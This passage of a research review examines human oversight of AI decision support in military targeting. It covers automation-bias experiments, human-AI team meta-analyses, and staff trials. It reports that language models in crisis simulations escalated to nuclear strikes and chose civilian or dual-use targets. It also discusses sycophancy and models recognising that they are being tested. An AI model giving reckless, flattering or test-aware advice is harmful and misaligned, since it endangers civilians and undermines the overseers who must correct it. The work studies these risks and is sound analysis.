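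Skill probably does not explain the whole difference between the cadets and the civilians. In the larger survey, people who got all five practice rounds right switched about seven percentage points less after AI advice than people who got none right. The cadets averaged about 1.25 more correct answers than the civilians, which at that rate would account for only about two of the nine points between the groups in the summary statistics. The difference in following wrong advice also remained after the adjustment for practice scores. But five questions measure skill only roughly, so neither calculation rules out a larger role for skill.

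Other differences between the groups are harder to adjust for. The civilian survey took place in 2022, before many people had used AI chatbots, and the cadet survey in 2025. All the cadets attended an American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference in results. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and in the regression a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

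The cadets also faced far less pressure than people in a targeting cell. They earned course credit worth 0.1% of the available points for a survey that took about 12 minutes. Ten rounds are too few for anyone to lose vigilance after a long run of correct advice. Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation. An officer reviewing a list of proposed targets sees the software's answer first and may never form an independent one, so the experiment may understate how often such an officer would follow wrong advice. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something the adviser had missed.

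### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that used a detailed replica of a decision-support system for military targeting. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many people fear. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and adding "explainable AI" features reduced it.

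This result seriously challenges the view that officers approve whatever the software proposes. The sample was more than eight times as large as West Point's, the participants belonged to a military that uses such systems in war, and the task was targeting itself. The result also suggests that people examine advice more carefully when more lives depend on it, which the aircraft experiment could not test.

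An officer might reject a recommended strike that would kill many civilians because they doubt that the software has identified the target correctly, or because they accept the identification but judge the expected harm excessive. Only the first reason is distrust of an algorithm. International humanitarian law requires the judgement about harm, and the officer might well reach the same conclusion if a human analyst had proposed the strike. It is also unclear whether reducing aversion to algorithms is an improvement, because if explanations make officers accept more recommendations of every kind, they will accept more wrong ones.

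Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are watching them and that no commander is waiting for the next target. The result is good evidence about how military personnel judge individual recommendations, but weaker evidence about how a staff would judge hundreds of them under orders to keep up.

### Whether more accurate advice gets less scrutiny

The user-level trade-off is about making the advice itself more accurate, which older research did but the aircraft and West Point experiments did not. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies published between 1983 and 2015, six of them in health care. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes the review as finding that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was "constantly highly accurate" than with automation whose accuracy varied between high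 and low.

Kahn and colleagues conclude from this that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. Their finding is slightly narrower, because it comes from comparing steady accuracy with changing accuracy. People who have seen a system perform badly for a while have a particular reason to keep checking it, so automation bias might differ less between a system that is always 95% accurate and one that is always 80% accurate.

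Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in single tasks, although many researchers had thought it occurred only when people had several tasks to do at once. These were typically diagnostic tasks in which the advice was hard to verify. An analyst does this kind of task when judging whether a pattern in someone's phone data indicates membership of an armed group. Lyell and Coiera warn that studies reported automation bias in very different ways, and that few tested whether it was significant compared with a control condition.

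*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared two fixed levels of reliability. The researchers had 193 people, mostly students, choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, weighing travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle. A program called the Recommender suggested one of the two vehicles. Its advice was reliable in 90% of missions for some participants and in 65% for others. The researchers also varied how much of the program's reasoning people could see. At the higher level, the display showed which hazards the program had considered and how it had adjusted its scores for them.

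Among people who saw the fuller display, those with the more reliable program rejected 65% of its wrong plans, compared with 76% for those with the less reliable program. The trade-off predicts this pattern, but the evidence is modest because reliability made no such difference among people with the simpler display, and the effect was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed all participants together.

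The more reliable program may still have led to fewer mistakes. It gave faulty information in 12 of the 120 missions, compared with 42 for the other program, and only some of those faults led to a wrong plan. If a similar share of faults did so for both programs, people using the more reliable one caught a smaller fraction of wrong plans but accepted fewer in total. As with Systems A and B, that advantage could disappear if an armed force used the more reliable program for many more missions.

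Accurate advice also has clear benefits. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, highly reliable aids made people more accurate than they were with no aid on a difficult task, but not on an easy one. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns clinicians about dangerous prescriptions, correct warnings greatly reduced prescribing errors. But participants also acted on warnings that were clinically wrong, and missed errors that the software failed to flag. The aircraft experiment could not detect such errors of omission.

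### When people and AI do better together

A commander deciding whether human review is worth the time needs to know whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

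People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (+0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

In one of the experiments, the AI alone was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, better than either alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

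The losses suggest that people wrongly rejected the AI's advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. Anyone who accepted all of the AI's answers about the hotel reviews would have scored 73%. The participants scored four points lower because they overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The same reasoning applies to most of the other losses, since people had the final say in more than 95% of the systems studied. These people had control, in that they could and did reject the AI's output, but they used that control poorly.

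In the user-level trade-off, competent software can therefore make human control less useful without eliminating it. Once the software outperforms its reviewers, each rejection is more likely to be a mistake, so a commander who looks only at average accuracy has a reason to discourage rejections. That reason holds only while the software continues to outperform them, as the System C example illustrated.

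The results also depended on the type of task. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (−0.27), as in approving or rejecting a target. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average difference was positive (+0.19) but not significantly different from zero. Drafting a plan is closer to this second type of task.

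Most of the AI in that analysis did not generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract their results. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The pattern is much the same, even though the AI is more capable. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

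The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the older analysis had assigned those parts in advance, too few to establish an effect. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new finding as a hypothesis, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The hypothesis is promising for targeting, where software might locate vehicles while analysts separately establish whether civilians are nearby.

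### Tests of remedies

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this does not establish that they help people catch errors. Gegoff and colleagues found that the fuller display helped people accept good advice from the less reliable program and sped up correct decisions (13.5 seconds on average, compared with 18). It did not help them reject bad advice. With the more reliable program, people rejected 65% of wrong plans with the fuller display and 67% with the simpler one. A related experiment on uncrewed vehicles, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found no benefit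 from showing the program's confidence.

When explanations fail to reduce over-reliance on AI advice, a likely reason is that people do not study them if they already expect the advice to be right. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites research covering five studies and 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem independently. A box drawn around a supposed tank in an image meets this condition because the analyst can look at the tank, but a suspicion score built from thousands of phone records is too laborious to check that way. Listing the factors behind the score may only make it look more convincing.

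Cognitive forcing functions make users stop and think, for instance by delaying the AI's advice until they have recorded their own judgement. *AI Watchdog* reports that these methods reduce automation bias more consistently than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But in an experiment where 373 participants assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three forcing methods did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. This result is worrying because the task is similar to judging whether a person poses a threat.

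Users also dislike being slowed down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people often found the methods that reduced over-reliance most to be frustrating or cumbersome. Too much interruption can also increase mental workload and worsen performance. Staff in a headquarters under pressure would be tempted to switch off a feature that interrupts them.

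In targeting, delayed advice suits questions an analyst can answer unaided, such as whether an image shows a tank. It is of little use when software searches millions of records and proposes a few people, because no analyst could first make that selection independently. An analyst could still assess each proposed person before seeing the software's score, but could not assess the people left off the list.

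The case for forced verification rests on the finding that people who check AI advice more thoroughly make better decisions, as they did in *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI that screens job applicants. But it is hard to get people to check. In 2017, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concluded that the remedies for automation bias tested until then, including those aimed at verification, had achieved little. *Check the box!* offers some first evidence that both the design of the software and how an organisation manages its use make a difference.

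The West Point comparison is encouraging about training, but it did not test a training course. Expertise alone does not seem to be enough to protect people from wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong advice biased the diagnoses of qualified physicians. A proper test of training would randomly assign officers to practise with a system that makes realistic errors, tell them afterwards which errors they missed, and measure what share they catch months later, after a long run of good advice.

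## Tests of AI models and of staffs that plan with them

How carefully officers need to review an AI model's advice depends on how often the advice is bad and how obvious its faults are. Since 2024, researchers have put language models into simulated crises to test whether they recommend reckless or unlawful actions and whether their answers are consistent. The US Air Force has also had staff plan operations with and without AI tools. The model tests do not involve users, and the staff trials mostly measured speed and plan quality, so both provide better evidence about competence than about user control.

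### Escalation in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models govern eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. One model played all eight countries in each simulation. Each day it chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model summarised the consequences. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

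The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Scores in some runs jumped by more than 50% in a single day, and the researchers found these jumps hard to predict. Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions in the neutral scenario, and about 0.2% of those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. One of GPT-4-Base's justifications was "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons.

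The models in these simulations acted as governments, and nobody could overrule them. A staff officer could have rejected every one of those strikes. Rivera and colleagues thought militaries were more likely to use models as advisers, but feared that people would follow the advice with little thought, which their simulations could not test. When a model is an adviser, the sudden jumps may matter more than the average score, because an officer who has read ten cautious recommendations has little reason to expect a reckless one next.

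Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that the alarm is premature. They repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed only things an ordinary user could change. One was the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. They also told the model to write down some thoughts on de-escalation before it acted, which added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. This reduced the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear strikes.

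Much of the escalation in such tests therefore depends on how researchers run the model. This is only partly reassuring, because if a few words can halve a model's aggressiveness, others can presumably increase it. An engineer may choose those words and the officer may never see them, as with the confidence threshold for a target list. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, so a lower score does not necessarily mean better advice.

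Newer models also escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them.

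GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The 17% appears to be a single game out of six, and Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, whose other features may explain some of the difference. Even so, a staff that had tried GPT-5.2 only in exercises without deadlines would have expected restraint from it in a crisis.

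### Comparison with human experts

None of these simulations included people, so they cannot show whether a model is more aggressive than the staff it would advise. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams played a wargame in which Chinese militia boats confront a US aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. They recommended a response and rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then had to respond again after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams of experts.

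GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was ten, and for GPT-4o it was nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon select targets automatically, but they were not more warlike in every respect, since all three models were also more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. The game has no correct answer, so a difference from the experts is not necessarily a mistake.

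The simulations had no equivalent of the experts' backgrounds. Telling a model that the players were all pacifists, or all "aggressive sociopaths", made no significant difference to what the simulated team did. The simulated players also hardly argued, and Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in their discussions. Staffs often appoint someone to attack their plan or play the enemy, and these models would have done that job badly.

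### Whether the advice stays the same

An officer who doubts a recommendation can ask for it again. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, tested what would happen, using the same Taiwan crisis and five models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The researchers collected 20 answers at a time and used a language-processing tool to score how similar in meaning each pair was:

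inconsistency = average of (1 − similarity) over all 190 pairs of answers

The researchers scored differences between texts on a scale from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate it, they altered ordinary texts. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37, so they treated scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference in meaning. By this standard, all five models gave inconsistent advice. Setting the temperature to zero to reduce randomness did not solve the problem. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could then produce more variation than randomness had.

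Current models are still inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from US and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and at Scale AI, which supplies language models to the US military. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model advised a state either to take no forceful action, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of a question five times.

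A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. The figure was 25% for DeepSeek and 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and a non-nuclear course in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which may account for a little of the disagreement. They had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether a group of officers would have been more consistent.

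Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, far below the rates in Payne's games. Payne's models were trying to win crises that unfolded over many turns, while these models gave a single piece of advice. Answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use were more common, ranging from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Their share averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may be sensible, since nuclear doctrines differ.

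A user who gets five different plans in response to one question has reason not to put much confidence in any of them. An officer who asks only once sees a single plan and gets no such warning, so a decision-support system could ask the model each question several times and show the range of answers. Consistent answers would not prove that the advice was good, however. Gemini, for example, gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

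### Unlawful and harmful targets

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera and colleagues' simulation to study targeting. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations of an air conflict among six imaginary countries. Only the location of the scenario varied, between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each of 14 turns, a country could take up to three of 30 actions. These included five strikes on civilian sites, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use sites, which serve both civilians and the military, such as a port or a power station.

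A deliberate strike on a purely civilian site violates the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, so Drinkall calls it a red line. Strikes on dual-use sites are a grey zone because they may be lawful, depending on the circumstances. Drinkall also gave each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks, which ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

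| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

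Six countries could take at most 252 actions in a simulation, so even Llama's civilian strikes were a small fraction of the actions available. Llama and Gemini differed by a statistically significant amount in civilian strikes, but GPT-4o did not differ significantly from either. Location had no significant effect on civilian strikes, but it affected dual-use strikes for two of the models, and Gemini chose 1.8 times as many in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. This is weak evidence of regional bias because there were only ten simulations for each model in each region.

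Half of the 30 actions were strikes of some kind, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human comparison. The red-line result is less worrying when a model acts only as an adviser, because the action list labelled the hospital as a hospital and any competent officer would reject a recommendation to strike it. The dual-use strikes would be much harder for a reviewer to judge, and all three models chose them far more often. Expected casualties also rose, and a reviewer who had found the early recommendations acceptable might examine the later, more harmful ones less closely.

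Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military planning means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The officers who receive the model's advice will seldom choose the model themselves.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its advice to what the user seems to want. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. If a commander asks, "This is the right bridge to hit, isn't it?", a sycophantic model may say yes even though it would have named a different bridge if asked neutrally. It may also abandon a sound recommendation because the commander sounded doubtful.

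Sycophancy weakens user control because questioning a system is one of the main ways to check it. Suppose, for illustration, that a commander's hunches are right half the time. An honest adviser agrees with 90% of the right hunches and 20% of the wrong ones, so a hunch it endorses is right 82% of the time. A sycophantic adviser agrees with 90% of the right hunches and 80% of the wrong ones, so a hunch it endorses is right only 53% of the time, barely better than without asking. The commander may still feel much surer, especially if the software has a good record on other questions. A more competent model could make this worse, since it can produce better arguments for whatever the commander already believes.

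None of these crisis simulations tested sycophancy directly, but in several, hints in the question affected the answer. Jensen and colleagues sometimes added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then recommended nuclear threats or strikes significantly more often, by four to eight percentage points, and the other five did not change significantly. A direct test would give a model the same intelligence several times, vary only the commander's stated opinion, and count how often the recommendation follows it.

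When a model changes its answer after a user questions it, the user can't easily tell why. The model may have corrected a real mistake or responded to the user's tone, or it might have answered differently the second time anyway. Asking neutrally and more than once helps, but checking the original images or reports is better because they don't change with the wording of the question.

### From the test to the headquarters

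Test results go out of date quickly. The models Rivera and colleagues tested date from 2023 or earlier, and by the time Jensen and colleagues published their benchmark in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models than the ones in it. A headquarters would also add its own instructions, documents and software tools to a model, and any of these could change the answers. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each configured system separately. They also cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

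Another difficulty is that recent models often write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, but a current model might well not believe this. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 justified a set of nuclear strikes as a way to force a halt "before Turn 20". The phrase is unsurprising because the game numbered its turns, but it suggests that the model was reasoning about a game rather than a war.

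Nobody knows which way this distorts the results. A model that treats a crisis as a game may be more aggressive than it would be in real use, and one that treats it as a safety test may be more careful. The second is more dangerous for users, because good test results would give them unjustified confidence. The West Point cadets, for instance, deferred more to an adviser that researchers had described as well tested.

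### The Air Force's DASH trials

Trials with military staff avoid some of these problems because they involve the people who would use the software. The US Air Force held three in Las Vegas in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The published results all come from the Air Force or its parent department, which wants to adopt such tools.

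In the first trial, in April, battle managers worked through a combat scenario unaided and then faced similar scenarios with the new tools. According to the Air Force's initial analysis, reported by the defence communications association AFCEA, decisions with the tools took a seventh of the time on average, and the software generated three times as many valid solutions. Because the unaided round came first, practice may explain some of the improvement in speed.

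In the second trial, in July, people and AI tools chose weapons for given targets. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, said that not all of the AI's plans were viable and that their faults were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as on a par with people's, which could be consistent with Claude's account, since people make unworkable plans too.

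The volume of output is a bigger obstacle to control than its accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The Department of War mentions one algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time before an adjustment. At that rate, 90 of the 300 solutions would be faulty, and a person who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to review all 300. A staff would look only at the few solutions that the software ranked highest, so its control would depend on how well it understood the ranking.

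The second trial came closest to studying control. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance, their workload and how they worked with the software. The Department of War concluded that AI can speed up decisions while "keeping humans at the center of the process". The department gave no figures to support this and did not report how many of the faulty recommendations the operators caught.

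*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account by Henley, reports that in the third trial, in September, American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce plans, while the AI tools took less than a minute. The Air Force, judging the plans itself, found 48% of the personnel's plans viable and tactically valid, and 97% of the best tool's plans viable.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most participants had trained for air operations, but the organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting naval vessel. They had to absorb about 20 pages of background, which they often forgot or misremembered. The company that made the best tool had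 reformatted all of this material so its software could process it. Writing candidate plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning, and Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general, and the tools may have had an easier task than in a real operation. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people supplied its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Weather was also behind the subtle error that Claude described in plans from the second trial. The 97% may therefore be weak evidence of how the software would cope with the kind of fault that reviewers find hardest to notice.

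If the figures do carry over to real operations, reviewers face the problem that Vaccaro and colleagues found in their meta-analysis, where people often made results worse by overruling an AI that was better than they were. People whose own plans work less than half the time may struggle to find the 3% of the software's plans that fail. Judging a plan may be easier than writing one, but the published results do not include a test of this. Even at a 3% failure rate, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one of ten plans from the best tool is not viable, if failures occur independently.

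Henley reports that the participants' trust in the software grew. One of them, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to regard some of its output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. Correcting and finishing a draft is a form of control, and Nguyen's description suggests that at least some participants exercised it. Growing trust alone is not evidence of control, because it could equally be the start of automation bias.

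Measuring control in such a trial would not be difficult. The organisers could insert plans with known faults into the software's output and count how many the staff reject, both early on and after hours of good advice. They could compare that rate with how often the same staff reject sound plans. The DASH series has continued, which gives them opportunities to do this. The Air Force Research Lab's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a follow-on experiment in May 2026 that four allied nations observed.

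### The 18th Airborne Corps comparison

The best-known claim about what AI can do for a military staff comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System in targeting exercises before Maven's large-scale use in the war against Iran. With about 20 people, the corps reportedly matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco. They do not say who judged the performance or how, and they mention no measure of user control.

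They also write that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. This may be a confusion with the staffing figures, since 2,000 is 100 times 20. If the corps had also worked 100 times faster, it would have performed far better than the Iraq cell, not comparably to it.

The two staffing figures may not be comparable. The 2,000 people in the Iraq cell were largely support staff, and they worked against a real enemy with the sensors and communications of 2003. The 20 relied on engineers, data specialists and networks that others had to provide. The claim is good evidence that software can replace much of the work of gathering and passing on information, but it does not show that 20 people can do all the thinking that 2,000 once did.

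The effect on control depends on which jobs disappeared. If most of the 2,000 copied coordinates from one system to another or chased up reports, the corps could automate that work and still have as many people to question each target, perhaps even with more time to do it. But if some of the 2,000 compared sources or looked for signs of civilians, the 20 would have to do that checking themselves for every target or leave it to Maven. In a large staff, more people can also notice that something is wrong, even when checking is not their job.

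## Surveys and interviews with analysts, officers and the public

A corps that runs its targeting with 20 people relies on software to read most of its reports. Intelligence analysts have a similar problem outside targeting. They interpret incomplete and sometimes false reports for a minister or commander who will probably never see them. If software summarises the reports first, it can leave out doubts about them before the analyst starts work. Researchers have studied this mainly through interviews and exercises, and have surveyed officers and the public about military AI more broadly. Their work is good evidence of people's opinions about AI but weaker evidence of how they use it.

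### From raw reports to a senior reader

Suppose an analyst has to judge whether an enemy brigade will move within a week. (The example and its numbers are invented.) Past experience suggests a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. Three reports then say that the brigade is about to move. One comes from an agent, one from an allied intelligence service and one from a news site. Each is three times as likely to appear if the brigade is about to move as if it is not, so the analyst can update the odds:

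new odds = old odds × 3 for each independent report

Three independent reports raise the odds to 9 to 1, a 90% chance. But if the ally and the news site both got the story from the same agent, there is only one independent report, and the chance is 50%. A language model that writes "three sources report that the brigade is preparing to move" omits whether the reports are independent.

The analyst then puts the probability into words. On a scale in slides from the US National Academies, "very likely" means 80–95% and "roughly even chance" means 45–55%. So the senior reader would see "very likely" when the evidence supports only "roughly even chance". If the reader asked about the sources, the analyst could truthfully say there were three reports.

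Even without AI, analysts can make judgements that do not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. The Butler Review, a 2004 inquiry into British intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, found this fault in several key judgements. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), who work with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, examined whether AI could make such failures more likely. Two British intelligence bodies commissioned their study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*. They spoke to 30 people in interviews and focus groups, including analysts and officials, and ran an exercise for 16 senior officials.

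One concern is that a model can merge sources of differing reliability into a single output. Another is that errors can compound when one model's output becomes the next model's input. Suppose one model translates an intercepted call, a second identifies the speakers and a third writes the summary, and each is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the summary is right only 73% of the time. A biased model can also influence what an agency collects next. The new data then share its bias, so the model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

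Facial recognition could introduce a similar doubt. Clearview AI, which claims to hold 2 billion images of faces from Russian social media, has offered its service to Ukraine, but Wood and colleagues say its overall reliability is unclear. If a summary only named the man in a photograph, its readers would not know that the identification may be unreliable.

AI could also reduce some of these errors. People interviewed by Hughes and colleagues suggested using it to corroborate sources, flag unusual reporting and generate arguments against a draft assessment. Software might detect, for example, that the three reports about the brigade share a phrase. Hughes and colleagues also argue that analysts who refuse to use AI may miss important material, and so breach the British standard that assessments be comprehensive.

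### Reducing several doubts to one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose a procedure for passing on a model's uncertainty, which they call "dimensionality reduction". The analyst starts with detailed information, such as the model's error rates and the origin of its training data, and reduces it to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency. The analyst then combines these into one rating of statistical confidence, which helps in choosing the probability word and the statement of confidence that the senior reader sees.

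Senior readers have little time, so there is a good case for giving them a single rating. One interviewee thought that a report "has gone wrong" if reading it takes any skill. But a single rating discards information that can matter. Suppose one detector finds only half of all enemy convoys but almost never raises a false alarm, and another finds nearly all of them but half of its alerts are false. An alert from the first is strong evidence that a convoy is there, and no alert from the second is strong evidence that there isn't one. If both detectors are rated "medium", the reader can't see this difference.

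The proposed remedy is to give everyone a plain-language assessment and provide technical details on request, perhaps in an annex. Officials could also attend a short expert briefing before an important decision. This would help with the convoy detectors but not with the brigade, because the mistake there concerns the sources and not the model's performance. To catch it, the analyst would have to open the three reports and find out where the information in each came from. Hughes and colleagues say that language models need to cite their sources accurately so that analysts can do this, but warn that checking by hand could use up the time the software saves.

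Showing analysts a model's uncertainty may not be enough to help them trust large AI models to the right degree when the evidence is uncertain. Developers are building tools that attach measures of uncertainty to their answers, but Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025) says it remains unclear how analysts use this information or how much it affects their reliance on the tools.

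### Senior British officials in an exercise

In Hughes and colleagues' exercise, 16 officials faced an imaginary threat to an election. Their intelligence included results from a fictional machine-learning classifier. They scrutinised these results much more than they normally would other intelligence, and all were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to establish its cause. They would have used the results to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision.

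This looks like the opposite of automation bias. However, the officials knew that the intelligence came from AI and that researchers were watching them, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed their behaviour. Officials might not ask the same questions about a real assessment. Most interviewees thought that final reports usually need only mention that AI played a part, because the analyst is responsible for allowing for its limits. A senior reader would then depend on the analyst's control over the system and have little means of checking that control.

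The officials also wanted other intelligence to corroborate the AI's results. That is a sensible safeguard if the other intelligence is independent, but less so if the same software selected which reports the analyst read.

Technical knowledge varied widely in the group, and the better-informed officials led the discussion. One official, who said "I know so little about AI", did not feel confident enough to make a decision. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to want less assurance as AI becomes familiar. That would be reasonable if the systems proved reliable, but a long record of reliability also led Bainbridge's plant operators to stop monitoring effectively.

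### Senior US officers

The best evidence on what makes officers trust military AI comes from an October 2023 survey at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train officers for senior command. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario to measure the effect of each. The officers imagined a large war against an equally strong enemy in which the US Army adopts a "new AI-enabled military technology". Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

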